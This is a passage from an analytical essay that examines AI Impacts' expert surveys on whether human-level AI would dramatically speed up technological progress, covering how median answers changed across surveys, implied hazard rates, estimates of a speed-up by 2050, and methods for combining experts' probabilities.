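| Vastly better, within two years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly better, within thirty years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

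Only one of the five medians changed, and it changed between 2016 and 2022, before the large shift in HLMI forecasts.

The share of respondents who chose each band is also available for the argument question. The 2016 shares below are those AI Impacts published with its 2022 results, and two differ by one percentage point from its original figures.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
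|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The top three bands add up to 51%, 54% and 53%. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* also gives 53% for 2023.

These answers changed more than the medians show. The share choosing "likely" rose by nine percentage points between 2016 and 2022. With samples of this size, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred, though one such difference is less surprising when there are five bands and three surveys to compare. The share choosing one of the two outer bands fell from 37% in 2016 to 27% in 2022, then rose to 32% in 2023. These changes largely cancelled out in the average answer, which is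 about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023 if we replace each band with its midpoint.

Grace and colleagues caption these results as the chance of a more than tenfold speed-up "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved", but that isn't quite what respondents judged, since the argument question doesn't mention HLMI.

### How HLMI forecasts could change while acceleration answers did not

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. (AI Impacts first reported 2059 for 2022, but later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the figure by a year.) Since the HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, it isn't surprising that the acceleration answers barely moved either. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is more interesting because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those surveys, and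 many researchers evidently changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive.

The change in the HLMI forecast doesn't seem to come from the survey's design. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. The two ways of asking about dates again gave different results in 2023. Questions with fixed years gave an even chance of HLMI within 34 years, and questions with fixed probabilities gave an even chance within 17. But even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

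The date of a dramatic speed-up after HLMI depends on when HLMI arrives and how long the speed-up takes to follow. AI Impacts asks about these separately. A researcher impressed by GPT-4 could therefore expect HLMI thirteen years sooner but give the same two-year and thirty-year answers, if they still thought factories, laboratories and regulators would need just as long to respond.

Even with unchanged medians, the earlier HLMI forecast in 2023 would bring forward the expected date of a speed-up. Suppose a person shares the combined HLMI forecast and the median acceleration answers, and thinks the delay doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. In 2023, that person would give a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that HLMI arrives by 2047 and a speed-up follows within two years, whereas in 2022 the same 10% would have applied to HLMI by 2060. For a speed-up within thirty years of HLMI, the chance is 40% (0.5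 × 0.8) in both years, but the latest possible date moves from 2090 to 2077. The unchanged medians therefore aren't evidence that researchers expected acceleration no sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

It is less obvious that the delay *should* be independent of the date. An earlier HLMI could raise the two-year answer, since the rapid progress that led to it might continue. Having thirteen fewer years to build robots, chip factories and power stations would lower the answer, since shortages of these could limit how much technology the new machines produce. Faster progress before HLMI could also lower it by raising the baseline for a tenfold increase. Most respondents in 2023 thought that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Respondents may have decided that these considerations roughly cancelled out, or they may not have connected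 the two questions at all, and the medians would look the same either way.

Forecasts for the 32 AI tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and forecasts for 11 of them moved later. So respondents brought HLMI forward far more than the nearer milestones. One possible reason is that they had come to expect AI to speed up AI research on the way to HLMI. The tenfold question would miss this acceleration because it covers only the years after HLMI. Another possible reason is that respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for the dates to move.

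### Did opinions about acceleration really stay the same?

The HLMI forecast also moves more easily than the acceleration medians. Grace and colleagues produce it by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year at which the average reaches 50%, so a change in almost anyone's answers changes the result at least slightly. A median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. If everyone who had given the tenfold speed-up a 50% chance within two years now gave it 90%, the median would still be 20%.

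Another question in the same surveys shows how a median can hide a change. Respondents estimated the chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The main table of acceleration results in Grace and colleagues' preprint contains only medians, so the answers to the tenfold question could have changed in a similar way without the table showing it. AI Impacts has released anonymized data from both surveys, so the means and quartiles could be compared.

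Sampling error could also hide some movement. With 298 answers ranked by size, the median for the wider group of researchers probably lies between the 132nd and the 166th. If the answers were spread as they were in 2016, when the middle half ran from 5% to 50%, those two positions would correspond to roughly 16% and 27%. This assumes that answers were evenly spaced between the quartiles and the median, which is surely not quite right. So a true two-year median of 25% in 2023 would be compatible with the result, but 40% would be very hard to reconcile with it.

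#### Round numbers

People who estimate probabilities tend to choose round numbers, and every median in the table of percentages is a multiple of ten. This rounding can keep a median the same while opinions change. Suppose 15% of respondents answer exactly 20%, and another 40% give a lower figure. If that 40% changed to any share between 35% and 50%, the median would still be 20%. When enough people change their minds, the median jumps to the next popular number. The rise from 50% to 60% for vastly better machines within thirty years may be such a jump, in which case it could reflect quite a small change of opinion.

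Rounding can hide only a small shift. If every respondent had added twenty points to the two-year answer between 2022 and 2023, the median would have risen from 20% to 40%, even with rounded answers.

More worryingly, some respondents may have misread the form. The two medians, 20% and 80%, add up to 100%. The thirty-year figure should include everything that happens in the first two years, but a person who thought the two boxes were meant to divide 100 points between "soon" and "later" might well enter 20 and 80. When AI Impacts cleaned the 2022 data, it removed some answers that appeared designed to add up to 100%, where this suggested a misunderstanding, including some from people who had given logically impossible answers elsewhere. Some misreadings could have survived, because a respondent who understood the question could also enter 20 and 80.

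This misreading is unlikely to explain the medians by itself. The question about vastly better machines has the same two boxes, and its medians add up to 60% in 2016 and 70% in the later surveys. The medians for the tenfold question could also add up to 100% without many individual pairs of answers doing so. Counting the pairs that add up to 100% in the released data would give a rough upper limit on how common the misreading was.

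#### Little thought

A respondent who has never considered the question may think "probably not" for two years and "probably" for thirty, and turn these into 20% and 80%. The wording is the same in each survey, so the answers would stay the same too, whatever happened in AI. This is plausible because, in 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. It might also explain why only the HLMI date moved. ChatGPT gave researchers an immediate reason to reconsider how soon machines might match people, but the pace of technology after that point remained a remote question.

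But respondents can't have been answering entirely by habit, because in all three surveys they gave lower probabilities to machines vastly better than humans than to a dramatic speed-up, at both time horizons. If they had been translating "probably not" and "probably" into numbers without reading closely, the medians for the two questions should have been about the same. A better test would compare people who had thought a lot about AI's long-term effects with people who had not. If the first group's answers changed between surveys and the second group's stayed at 20% and 80%, the stability of the overall median would be weak evidence about informed opinion.

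#### Stable beliefs

The remaining explanation is that researchers held much the same views about acceleration throughout. The surveys mostly reached different people, however. In 2023 the median respondent had worked for five years in the area of AI they knew longest, so about half had entered that area in 2018 or later, after the first survey. Stability would therefore mean that newcomers gave about the same answers as earlier researchers, rather than that individuals kept the same opinion for seven years.

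To track how individuals' answers changed, AI Impacts contacted everyone in 2022 who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and gave those who took part again the same questions as before. Its summary of the 2022 results doesn't include separate acceleration answers for this group. If many of their answers had changed a lot, some up and some down, while the median stayed the same, that would suggest that many were guessing. Answers close to their earlier ones would be much better evidence of a settled view.

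The argument question provides the best evidence that opinion as a whole changed little. Its average answer varied by only about a point across the three surveys, and an average, unlike a median, reflects changes at every level of belief if they are large enough to move people between bands. But it is a different question, and 2022 and 2023 respondents could have become more confident in a speed-up from sheer numbers of machines without changing their minds about a feedback loop. The results for the tenfold question itself support only the weaker conclusion that the middle of the distribution did not shift much, and a shift of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

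### The fourth survey

For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, according to Portfolio. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

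The HLMI forecast moved again in 2024, when respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. The time between the survey and that 50% date had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. AI Impacts published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

This survey's answers to the acceleration questions were not available as of early October 2026. Neither AI Impacts' short description of the results nor Portfolio's article includes them, so the most recent available answers to the tenfold question are three years old.

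The medians may have changed in 2024, even though they had stayed the same twice before. Another median did change after holding steady. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it was 10%, although the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When many people choose round numbers, a modest change in opinion can double a median that had not moved before. The median answer to the two-year question could have risen to 25% or 30% in the same way.

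## What the gap between the two-year and thirty-year answers implies

The two-year and thirty-year answers to the tenfold question overlap, since a speed-up within two years of HLMI is also within thirty. A person who answers 20% and 80% therefore gives a 20% chance that the speed-up comes in the first two years, 60% that it comes in the next twenty-eight, and 20% that it comes later or never. That averages ten percentage points a year for the first two years and about two a year for the next twenty-eight. So even though the two-year answer is only 20%, it implies that the speed-up is much more likely in an average year just after HLMI than in an average later year.

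This assumes that respondents understood the overlap, and most of them probably did. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, 196 of the 2,778 participants in 2023 gave impossible answers about when milestones would be reached, with probabilities that fell as the period grew longer. Only seven of those 196 gave answers that added up to 100%, which suggests that few were dividing 100 points between the periods.

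### A falling hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a speed-up comes in a given year if it has not come before. Suppose it has the same value, *h*, every year. The chance of no speed-up in two years is then (1 − *h*)². A two-year answer of 20% makes this 0.8, so *h* is about 10.6%. Thirty years are fifteen two-year periods, so the chance of no speed-up in thirty years is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. A constant hazard rate would therefore give a thirty-year answer of about 96.5%.

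The median thirty-year answer was only 80%, so the hazard must be lower, on average, after the second year. Between year two and year thirty, the chance that no speed-up has happened falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a factor of 0.25 over twenty-eight years. The twenty-eighth root of 0.25 is about 0.952, so the hazard averages about 4.8% a year, less than half the rate in the first two years.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop in hazard. If the true two-year median were 16%, near the low end of what the 2023 sample allows, a constant hazard would still give 93% by year thirty. The two-year figure would have to be about 10% for a constant hazard to give 80%.

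The same calculation works for the other questions with these two horizons, including the superintelligence question in Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

| Question and respondents | Median, 2 years | Year 30 under a constant hazard | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up, 2023 | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines, 2023 | 10% | 79% | 60% |
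| Superintelligence, all groups | 10% | 79% | 75% |
| Superintelligence, AGI | 15% | 91% | 90% |
| Superintelligence, PT-AI | 10% | 79% | 60% |
| Superintelligence, EETN | 5% | 54% | 55% |
| Superintelligence, TOP100 | 5% | 54% | 50% |

Three of Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave medians within four percentage points of what a constant hazard would give. So asking people about two and thirty years together doesn't always produce answers that imply a falling hazard, although these groups were small and were asked about a different event.

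A person could arrive at a falling hazard by believing that a tenfold speed-up may never come, perhaps because progress runs into physical limits. Suppose it never comes in a share *c* of cases, and in the rest the hazard is constant, with a chance *s* of no speed-up in each year. Then (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*²) must equal 0.2 and (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*³⁰) must equal 0.8. The solution is a *c* of about 19% and a hazard of about 13% a year in the remaining cases. Nearly all of the 20% chance of no speed-up within thirty years is then the chance that it never comes.

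Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. Suppose a person thinks there is a one-in-six chance that HLMI sets off a rapid feedback loop, with a 50% chance of a speed-up each year, and that otherwise the yearly chance is only 4.6%. This person would answer 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. If two years pass without a speed-up, the probability they give to the feedback loop drops from 17% to about 5%. Their estimate of the hazard falls because of what they have learned, even if the actual hazard has not changed.

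The medians fit either belief equally well, but the two beliefs lead to different forecasts if thirty years pass after HLMI without a speed-up. Under the first, a speed-up has almost certainly become impossible by then, while under the second it still has a chance of nearly 5% every year.

### Five years after HLMI

AI Impacts did not include a five-year horizon in the tenfold question, but one can be interpolated for comparison with the argument question, which refers to a period of less than five years. With a hazard of 4.8% a year from year two onward, the chance that no speed-up has come by year five is 0.8 × 0.952³, or about 0.69. The interpolated five-year figure is therefore about 31%, though it depends a good deal on the shape of the curve.

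| Shape of the curve | Chance within 5 years | Time until an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from year 2 to year 30 | 26% | 16 years |
| Hazard of 4.8% a year from year 2 | 31% | 11.5 years |
| Never in 19% of cases, constant hazard in the rest | 41% | 7 years |

In 2023, 47% of answers to the argument question were below the 41–60% band and 24% were in it, so the median would be about 43% if answers within the band were evenly spread. That is twelve percentage points above the interpolated 31%, but only two above the figure in the last row of the table.

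Even answers twelve points apart are consistent, because the argument question has a different starting point and is only about whether the feedback loop "could" have this effect. Someone might give the argument a 50% chance of being correct and, if it is correct, a 60% chance that the loop actually runs that fast. The chance of a speed-up by this route would then be 30% (0.5 × 0.6), almost exactly the interpolated figure. However, the phrase "more than an order of magnitude" is stricter than "e.g. by a factor of ten", which should have made people more sceptical of the argument.

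The caption in the preprint by Grace and colleagues places these answers within five years of HLMI, which could lead readers to think that respondents gave a tenfold speed-up about an even chance in that period. The numbers would be consistent even if the caption were accurate. A constant annual hazard of 10.6% gives a 43% chance after five years, and the hazard would then have to drop to about 4.1% for the chance to reach 80% at year thirty. But any five-year figure between 20% and 80% is logically possible, so agreement between the two questions is weak evidence that respondents had a single curve in mind.

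### Why the medians may not be anyone's belief

It is convenient to speak of "a person who answers 20% and 80%", but perhaps few respondents did. AI Impacts took the median of the two-year answers and the median of the thirty-year answers separately, and different people can be in the middle of each list. Suppose there are three respondents:

- Ana answers 5% and 80%.
- Ben answers 20% and 96%.
- Chloe answers 60% and 70%.

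The median answers are 20% for two years and 80% for thirty, but none of the three gave both figures. The medians suggest that the hazard falls after the second year, although only Chloe's does, while Ana's rises and Ben's stays constant.

Another question in the 2023 survey shows the problem in real data. Participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The means add up to 100%, but the medians that AI Impacts reports are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Because the five outcomes cover every possibility, these medians can't together represent one person's consistent view.

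The tenfold medians imply that at least some respondents expected the hazard to fall. If every respondent had believed in a constant hazard, anyone with a higher two-year answer would also have had a higher thirty-year answer. The median two-year answer of 20% would then have corresponded to a thirty-year median of 96.5%, but the actual thirty-year median was 80%. The respondents who expected a fall could still be a minority. Someone who gave 10% for two years could give 79% for thirty while believing in a constant hazard, and in 2016 at least a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less for two years.

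Averaging forecasts can produce a falling hazard that no individual forecaster expects. Müller and Bostrom's overall medians, 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, are close to a constant hazard, but their means, 19% and 62%, imply a hazard of 10% a year for the first two years and under 3% a year after that. Averaging people who expect a speed-up soon with people who doubt it will ever come makes the hazard fall over time, just as one person's uncertainty between a fast and a slow path does.

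Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers about when machines will be able to do all human work. He suggests describing the result with the words "the median expert thinks", but admits that this is a big simplification, because no expert was directly asked about the years in his summary. AI Impacts didn't ask about five years either, so the interpolated 31% is a reasonable guess at what the median would have been, not a finding of the survey.

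### The chance of a speed-up by 2050

The 20% and 80% estimates assume that HLMI has arrived. The chance of a tenfold speed-up by a calendar year, such as 2050, also depends on when HLMI arrives. One can estimate it by multiplying, for each possible arrival year *t*, the chance that HLMI arrives in that year by the chance of a speed-up within the remaining 2050 − *t* years, and then adding up the products.

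The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between these points rises two percentage points a year. The calculation below extends that line to 2050 and treats the first 10% as if HLMI arrived exactly in 2027. It models the delay after HLMI with the curve that has a hazard of 10.6% a year for the first two years and 4.8% a year after that.

| Arrival of HLMI | Chance of arrival | Average chance of a speed-up by 2050 | Product |
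|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% | 72% | 7.2% |
| 2027 to 2037 | 20% | 63% | 12.7% |
| 2037 to 2047 | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 2047 to 2050 | 6% | 14% | 0.9% |
| After 2050 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to about 29%. Most of this comes from the 30% chance that HLMI arrives by 2037, because a later arrival leaves less time for a speed-up before 2050.

The same 2023 survey forecast differs somewhat from the straight line. According to Adamczewski, the chance of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, slightly sooner than on the line, and takes from 2047 to 2110 to climb from 50% to 80%. Using these points changes the result by less than half a percentage point. The assumed distribution of the delay matters more. The chance of the speed-up by 2050 is 25% with a straight line from year two to year thirty, and 34% if the speed-up never comes in 19% of cases.

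The result depends most on the date of HLMI. The next table repeats the calculation with the original delay curve and different HLMI forecasts. Portfolio gives the 50% date from the 2024 survey but no 10% date, so the calculation keeps 2027 as the 10% date.

| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date | Speed-up by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 21% |
| HLMI, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 19% |
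| HLMI, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 29% |
| HLMI, 2024 | 2027 (assumed) | 2042 | 36% |
| FAOL, 2023 | 2037 | 2116 | 8% |

The last row uses the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) in place of the one for HLMI. This is a fair test for anyone who thinks that the two milestones are the same event and that people thought about it more carefully when they considered occupations. It lowers the chance from 29% to 8%, a much bigger change than any that comes from using a different delay curve. Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions and gets a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. Spreading the first 20% evenly over the years from 2023 gives about an 11% chance of a speed-up by 2050.

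All of these figures assume that the delay after HLMI doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, which can't be confirmed from the survey. If HLMI arriving by 2037 were only half as likely to lead to a speed-up by 2050 as the table assumes, the total would fall from 29% to 19%. If HLMI arriving by 2037 always led to a speed-up by 2050, the total would rise to 39%.

The calculation also leaves out any tenfold speed-up that weaker AI causes before HLMI, which would raise the estimate. Like the HLMI forecast, it assumes that science continues without major disruption, so accounting for wars and bans would lower the estimate. The HLMI answers from 2023 and 2024 seem to imply a chance of roughly 20% to 40%, but the FAOL answers would put it at around 10%.

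### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues don't explain why the thirty-year answers are so much higher than the two-year ones. Possible reasons include delays in adopting AI, slow experiments such as drug trials, and the time it takes to build new factories, power stations and laboratories. HLMI as AI Impacts defines it could do the building work, but only once there are enough robots.

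Researchers seem to think physical work is hard for AI. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new home within 17 years, but they expected most of the 39 listed tasks to be feasible within ten. The wiring forecast is about the time before HLMI, so it is only indirect evidence about delays afterwards.

Delays can explain why the two-year answer is low, but not why the medians imply a falling hazard (the yearly chance of a speed-up if none has happened yet). If factories had to come first, the hazard would be low just after HLMI and would rise as the factories opened. To produce these medians, respondents must also have seen some chance that delays would hardly matter, or that a speed-up would already be under way when HLMI arrived. Those who compared the future with the pace of technology at the time of the survey could easily have expected a speed-up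 before HLMI.

The FAOL forecasts suggest that respondents did not expect delays to last indefinitely. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the 50% date for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Thirty years after HLMI would be 2072. If the 2023 answer of 80% still held, a dramatic speed-up would probably come while there were still occupations that machines could not take over. Most respondents apparently didn't expect the obstacles to automating those occupations to hold back technology as a whole for thirty years. However, this inference combines answers from different people, some of whom may have disagreed about what the milestones mean.

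Part of the gap may instead reflect a habit of giving higher numbers to longer periods. AI Impacts showed both periods together, which could lead people to choose a low number for the shorter one and a high number for the longer one. In 2023, it asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%, according to Adamczewski. Each doubling of the period added twenty points, so respondents seem more likely to have used a rule of thumb than to have calculated their answers.

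But respondents don't automatically raise their answers for longer periods. Their median probabilities of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 2% and 10%. Since the median was only 10% even over fifty years, habit alone can't have pushed the thirty-year answer to 80%. Habit could have affected the exact figure, and an answer of 70% or 90% might have expressed much the same opinion. Those answers would put the hazard after year two at 3.4% or 7.2% a year instead of 4.8%, still below the 10.6% a year of the first two years.

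Answers from people who saw only one period would be better evidence. The 2023 survey included a similar comparison on another question. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, with no time limit, and another group estimated the chance of this "within the next 100 years". The median was 5% in both groups, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. Respondents may have thought that such a disaster would come within a century if it came at all. People may also pay little attention to a time limit when they have no other period to compare it with. In that case, separate groups asked about two years and thirty years might give answers much closer together than 20% and 80%.

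## Combining many experts' probabilities into one estimate

The 20% and 80% are medians, but AI Impacts could have published different figures by combining the same answers in other ways. The method matters for the tenfold question because respondents disagree so much.

### Three summaries of the same five answers

Suppose five people answer the two-year question with 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is the middle answer when we rank them by size, which is 20%. The arithmetic mean of *n* probabilities is their sum divided by *n*:

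(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* = (1% + 5% + 20% + 50% + 90%) / 5 ≈ 33%

For the geometric mean of odds, we turn each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). The five answers become 1/99, 1/19, 1/4, 1 and 9. We then multiply the odds and take the *n*th root:

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = (1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.26

Converting *G* back to a probability gives *G* / (1 + *G*), or about 21%. This is close to the median of 20% only because of the numbers in this example. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 90%, the geometric mean of odds would give 30%, the mean would be 35% and the median would still be 20%.

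The conversion to odds is necessary because a geometric mean of the raw probabilities would give a 13.5% chance of a speed-up and a 51.9% chance of no speed-up, which add up to only 65%. In *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion, one contributor gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. Combining their odds gives a 95.2% chance of rain. Doing the same with their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, gives 4.8%, so the two results add up to 100%.

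### What each summary is good for

The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, since half the respondents gave that figure or less and half gave it or more. It stays the same however extreme the other answers are. This is useful if the extreme answers are careless, but it discards information if the people who gave them know something the others don't.

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but can't tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 3.2%.

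The geometric mean of odds suits someone who treats every answer as a measure of the strength of the evidence. It counts a move from 1% to 0.1% about as much as a move from 50% to 91%, since both change the odds roughly tenfold. It also changes consistently with new evidence. Suppose our five respondents all see a result that is three times as likely if a speed-up is coming as if it isn't. Each should triple their odds, which also triples the combined odds and raises the combined estimate from 21% to 44%. The mean lacks this property, since the mean of the five new answers is 46%, while tripling the odds of the old mean gives 60%. Someone who prefers the mean can reply that the result is also evidence for trusting the respondents who most expected it, so those respondents should now get more weight. Reweighting the five this way gives 60%, but few people who report a mean do this.

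### Answers of 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds has a serious weakness in survey data. The table shows what happens to the three summaries if the lowest of the five answers falls further.

| Lowest answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 33% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 33% | 9% |
| 0% | 20% | 33% | 0% |

A single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate 0%, even if everyone else gives 90%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If the answers include both, the combined estimate is undefined.

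Adamczewski had this problem when he reanalysed the 2023 timing forecasts, because many respondents had entered exactly 0% or 100%. One remedy is to replace every answer beyond some limit with the limit, for example treating 0% as 1%. But the result depends heavily on the limit. If our lowest respondent had said 0%, a limit of 1% would give a combined estimate of 21%, and a limit of 0.01% would give 9%. Adamczewski therefore did not use the method for a headline figure. He found that the ordinary mean of the survey data roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. For our five answers, those limits give 33%, which is also close to the ordinary mean. He considers such limits extreme, since half the respondents had to name the years by which the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

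It is also unclear how literally respondents meant these answers. In a forum discussion of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one commenter thought it would be strange to write 100% and mean something like 90%, and concluded that these respondents were overconfident. Respondents may instead have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues suspected this had happened with a 2023 question about how much AI progress would have been lost with half the funding, computing or other inputs, because they found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected.

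### Extremizing

Averages are often too cautious when forecasters know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the forecast should be 4/5. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3 in both cases.

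Extremizing corrects for this. It moves the combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With separate flips of the coin, the right power is 2, because the odds should rise from 2 to 4. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a similar example with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters have each seen one flip land heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that tomorrow's flip will too. If they saw separate flips, the combined forecast should be 3/4, which takes a power of only about 1.6. For our five respondents, a power of 1.5 turns the combined odds of 0.26 into 0.13, lowering the estimate from 21% to about 12%.

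#### How much the forecasters share

Satopää and colleagues work out how the right amount of extremizing depends on shared information. In their model, an event happens if many small pieces of evidence for and against it add up to a positive total, and each forecaster sees only some of the pieces. Suppose each of *N* forecasters sees a share *δ* of all the evidence, any two of them have a fraction *λ* of their evidence in common, and all of them together see a share *δ*′. The typical multiplier is then

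*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*) × √((1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δ*′))

The multiplier applies to the average of the forecasts on a scale based on the normal curve. Averaging on this scale is very similar to averaging the logarithms of the odds. The multiplier is 6.7 if five forecasters each see a tenth of the evidence and share none of it, but only 1.1 if they share nine tenths of their evidence and each sees a small piece that nobody else does.

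AI researchers probably share most of their information. They publish at the same conferences and have read the same arguments about feedback loops, so the 298th answer is unlikely to contain much evidence that the first 297 lack. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises little extremizing for a team that works closely together and a lot for forecasts from widely different sources. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount to rise with the number of forecasters and their expertise, and to fall with shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. The large number of people who answered the tenfold question therefore favors more extremizing, but the question is among the hardest to forecast, which favors less.

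The wide spread of the 2016 answers could still be an argument for extremizing. Researchers who all used the same information in the same way would give the same answer, but the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 19 in odds. Satopää and colleagues count different uses of the same information as diversity, which would justify extremizing. However, people can also differ because they read "dramatically increase" differently or because they guessed, and neither adds evidence. The model used by Satopää and colleagues also assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for the tenfold question yet.

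#### Away from what?

Pushing a forecast away from 50% makes sense if forecasters would have said 50% before seeing any evidence, as the model of Satopää and colleagues assumes. But a tenfold rise in the rate of technological progress within two years would be extraordinary, and many people would start much lower. Suppose our five respondents all started at 5%, and their separate evidence raised the combined estimate to 21%. Extremizing should then move the estimate further above 5%. The evidence multiplied the odds by about 4.9, and raising this factor to the power 1.5 gives 11. The estimate becomes 37%, instead of the 12% we get by extremizing away from 50%. Even the direction of the correction therefore depends on respondents' starting points, which AI Impacts did not ask for.

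Forecasting researchers have good evidence that extremizing (raising the odds to a power above 1, which moves probabilities away from 50%) improves forecasts of international events. They can choose the power by trying several on past questions with known outcomes, but the tenfold question has no known outcomes. A power of 1.5 would change the medians of 20% and 80% to 11% and 89%. The hazard rate (the yearly chance of a speed-up if none has happened yet) would then rise from 5.7% in the first two years to 7.2% afterwards, instead of falling from 10.6% to 4.8%. With no way to test the power, it seems better to leave the medians unchanged.

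### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the timing forecasts

Grace and colleagues combine the timing forecasts by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times as high. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers. This hardly changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

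He also had to choose between averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year and averaging the years they gave for each probability. The mean of the years is useless here because a few people gave enormous numbers. When respondents named the number of years until a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median was 40 and the mean was about 508,000. Medians avoid this problem, and they give the same result for years and probabilities. If the median probability for 2070 is 50%, half the respondents have reached 50% by 2070, so 2070 is also the median year in which respondents reach 50%.

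Adamczewski's preferred version uses medians and combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight for each question.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues published a 50% date of 2116, slightly later than the one in Adamczewski's table.)

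His 50% date is 26 years later than the usual HLMI figure. He notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each question separately, so most of the difference seems to come from including the FAOL answers. The choice between mean and median matters more toward the ends of the curve. A few respondents with high probabilities pull the mean above the median in early years, and a few doubters lower it in late years. A mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents are still close to zero, which helps explain why the FAOL forecast doesn't get there until 2843.

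Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it only because it gives the same curve in both directions, and he considers the mean of probabilities a reasonable alternative.

### What carries over to the tenfold question

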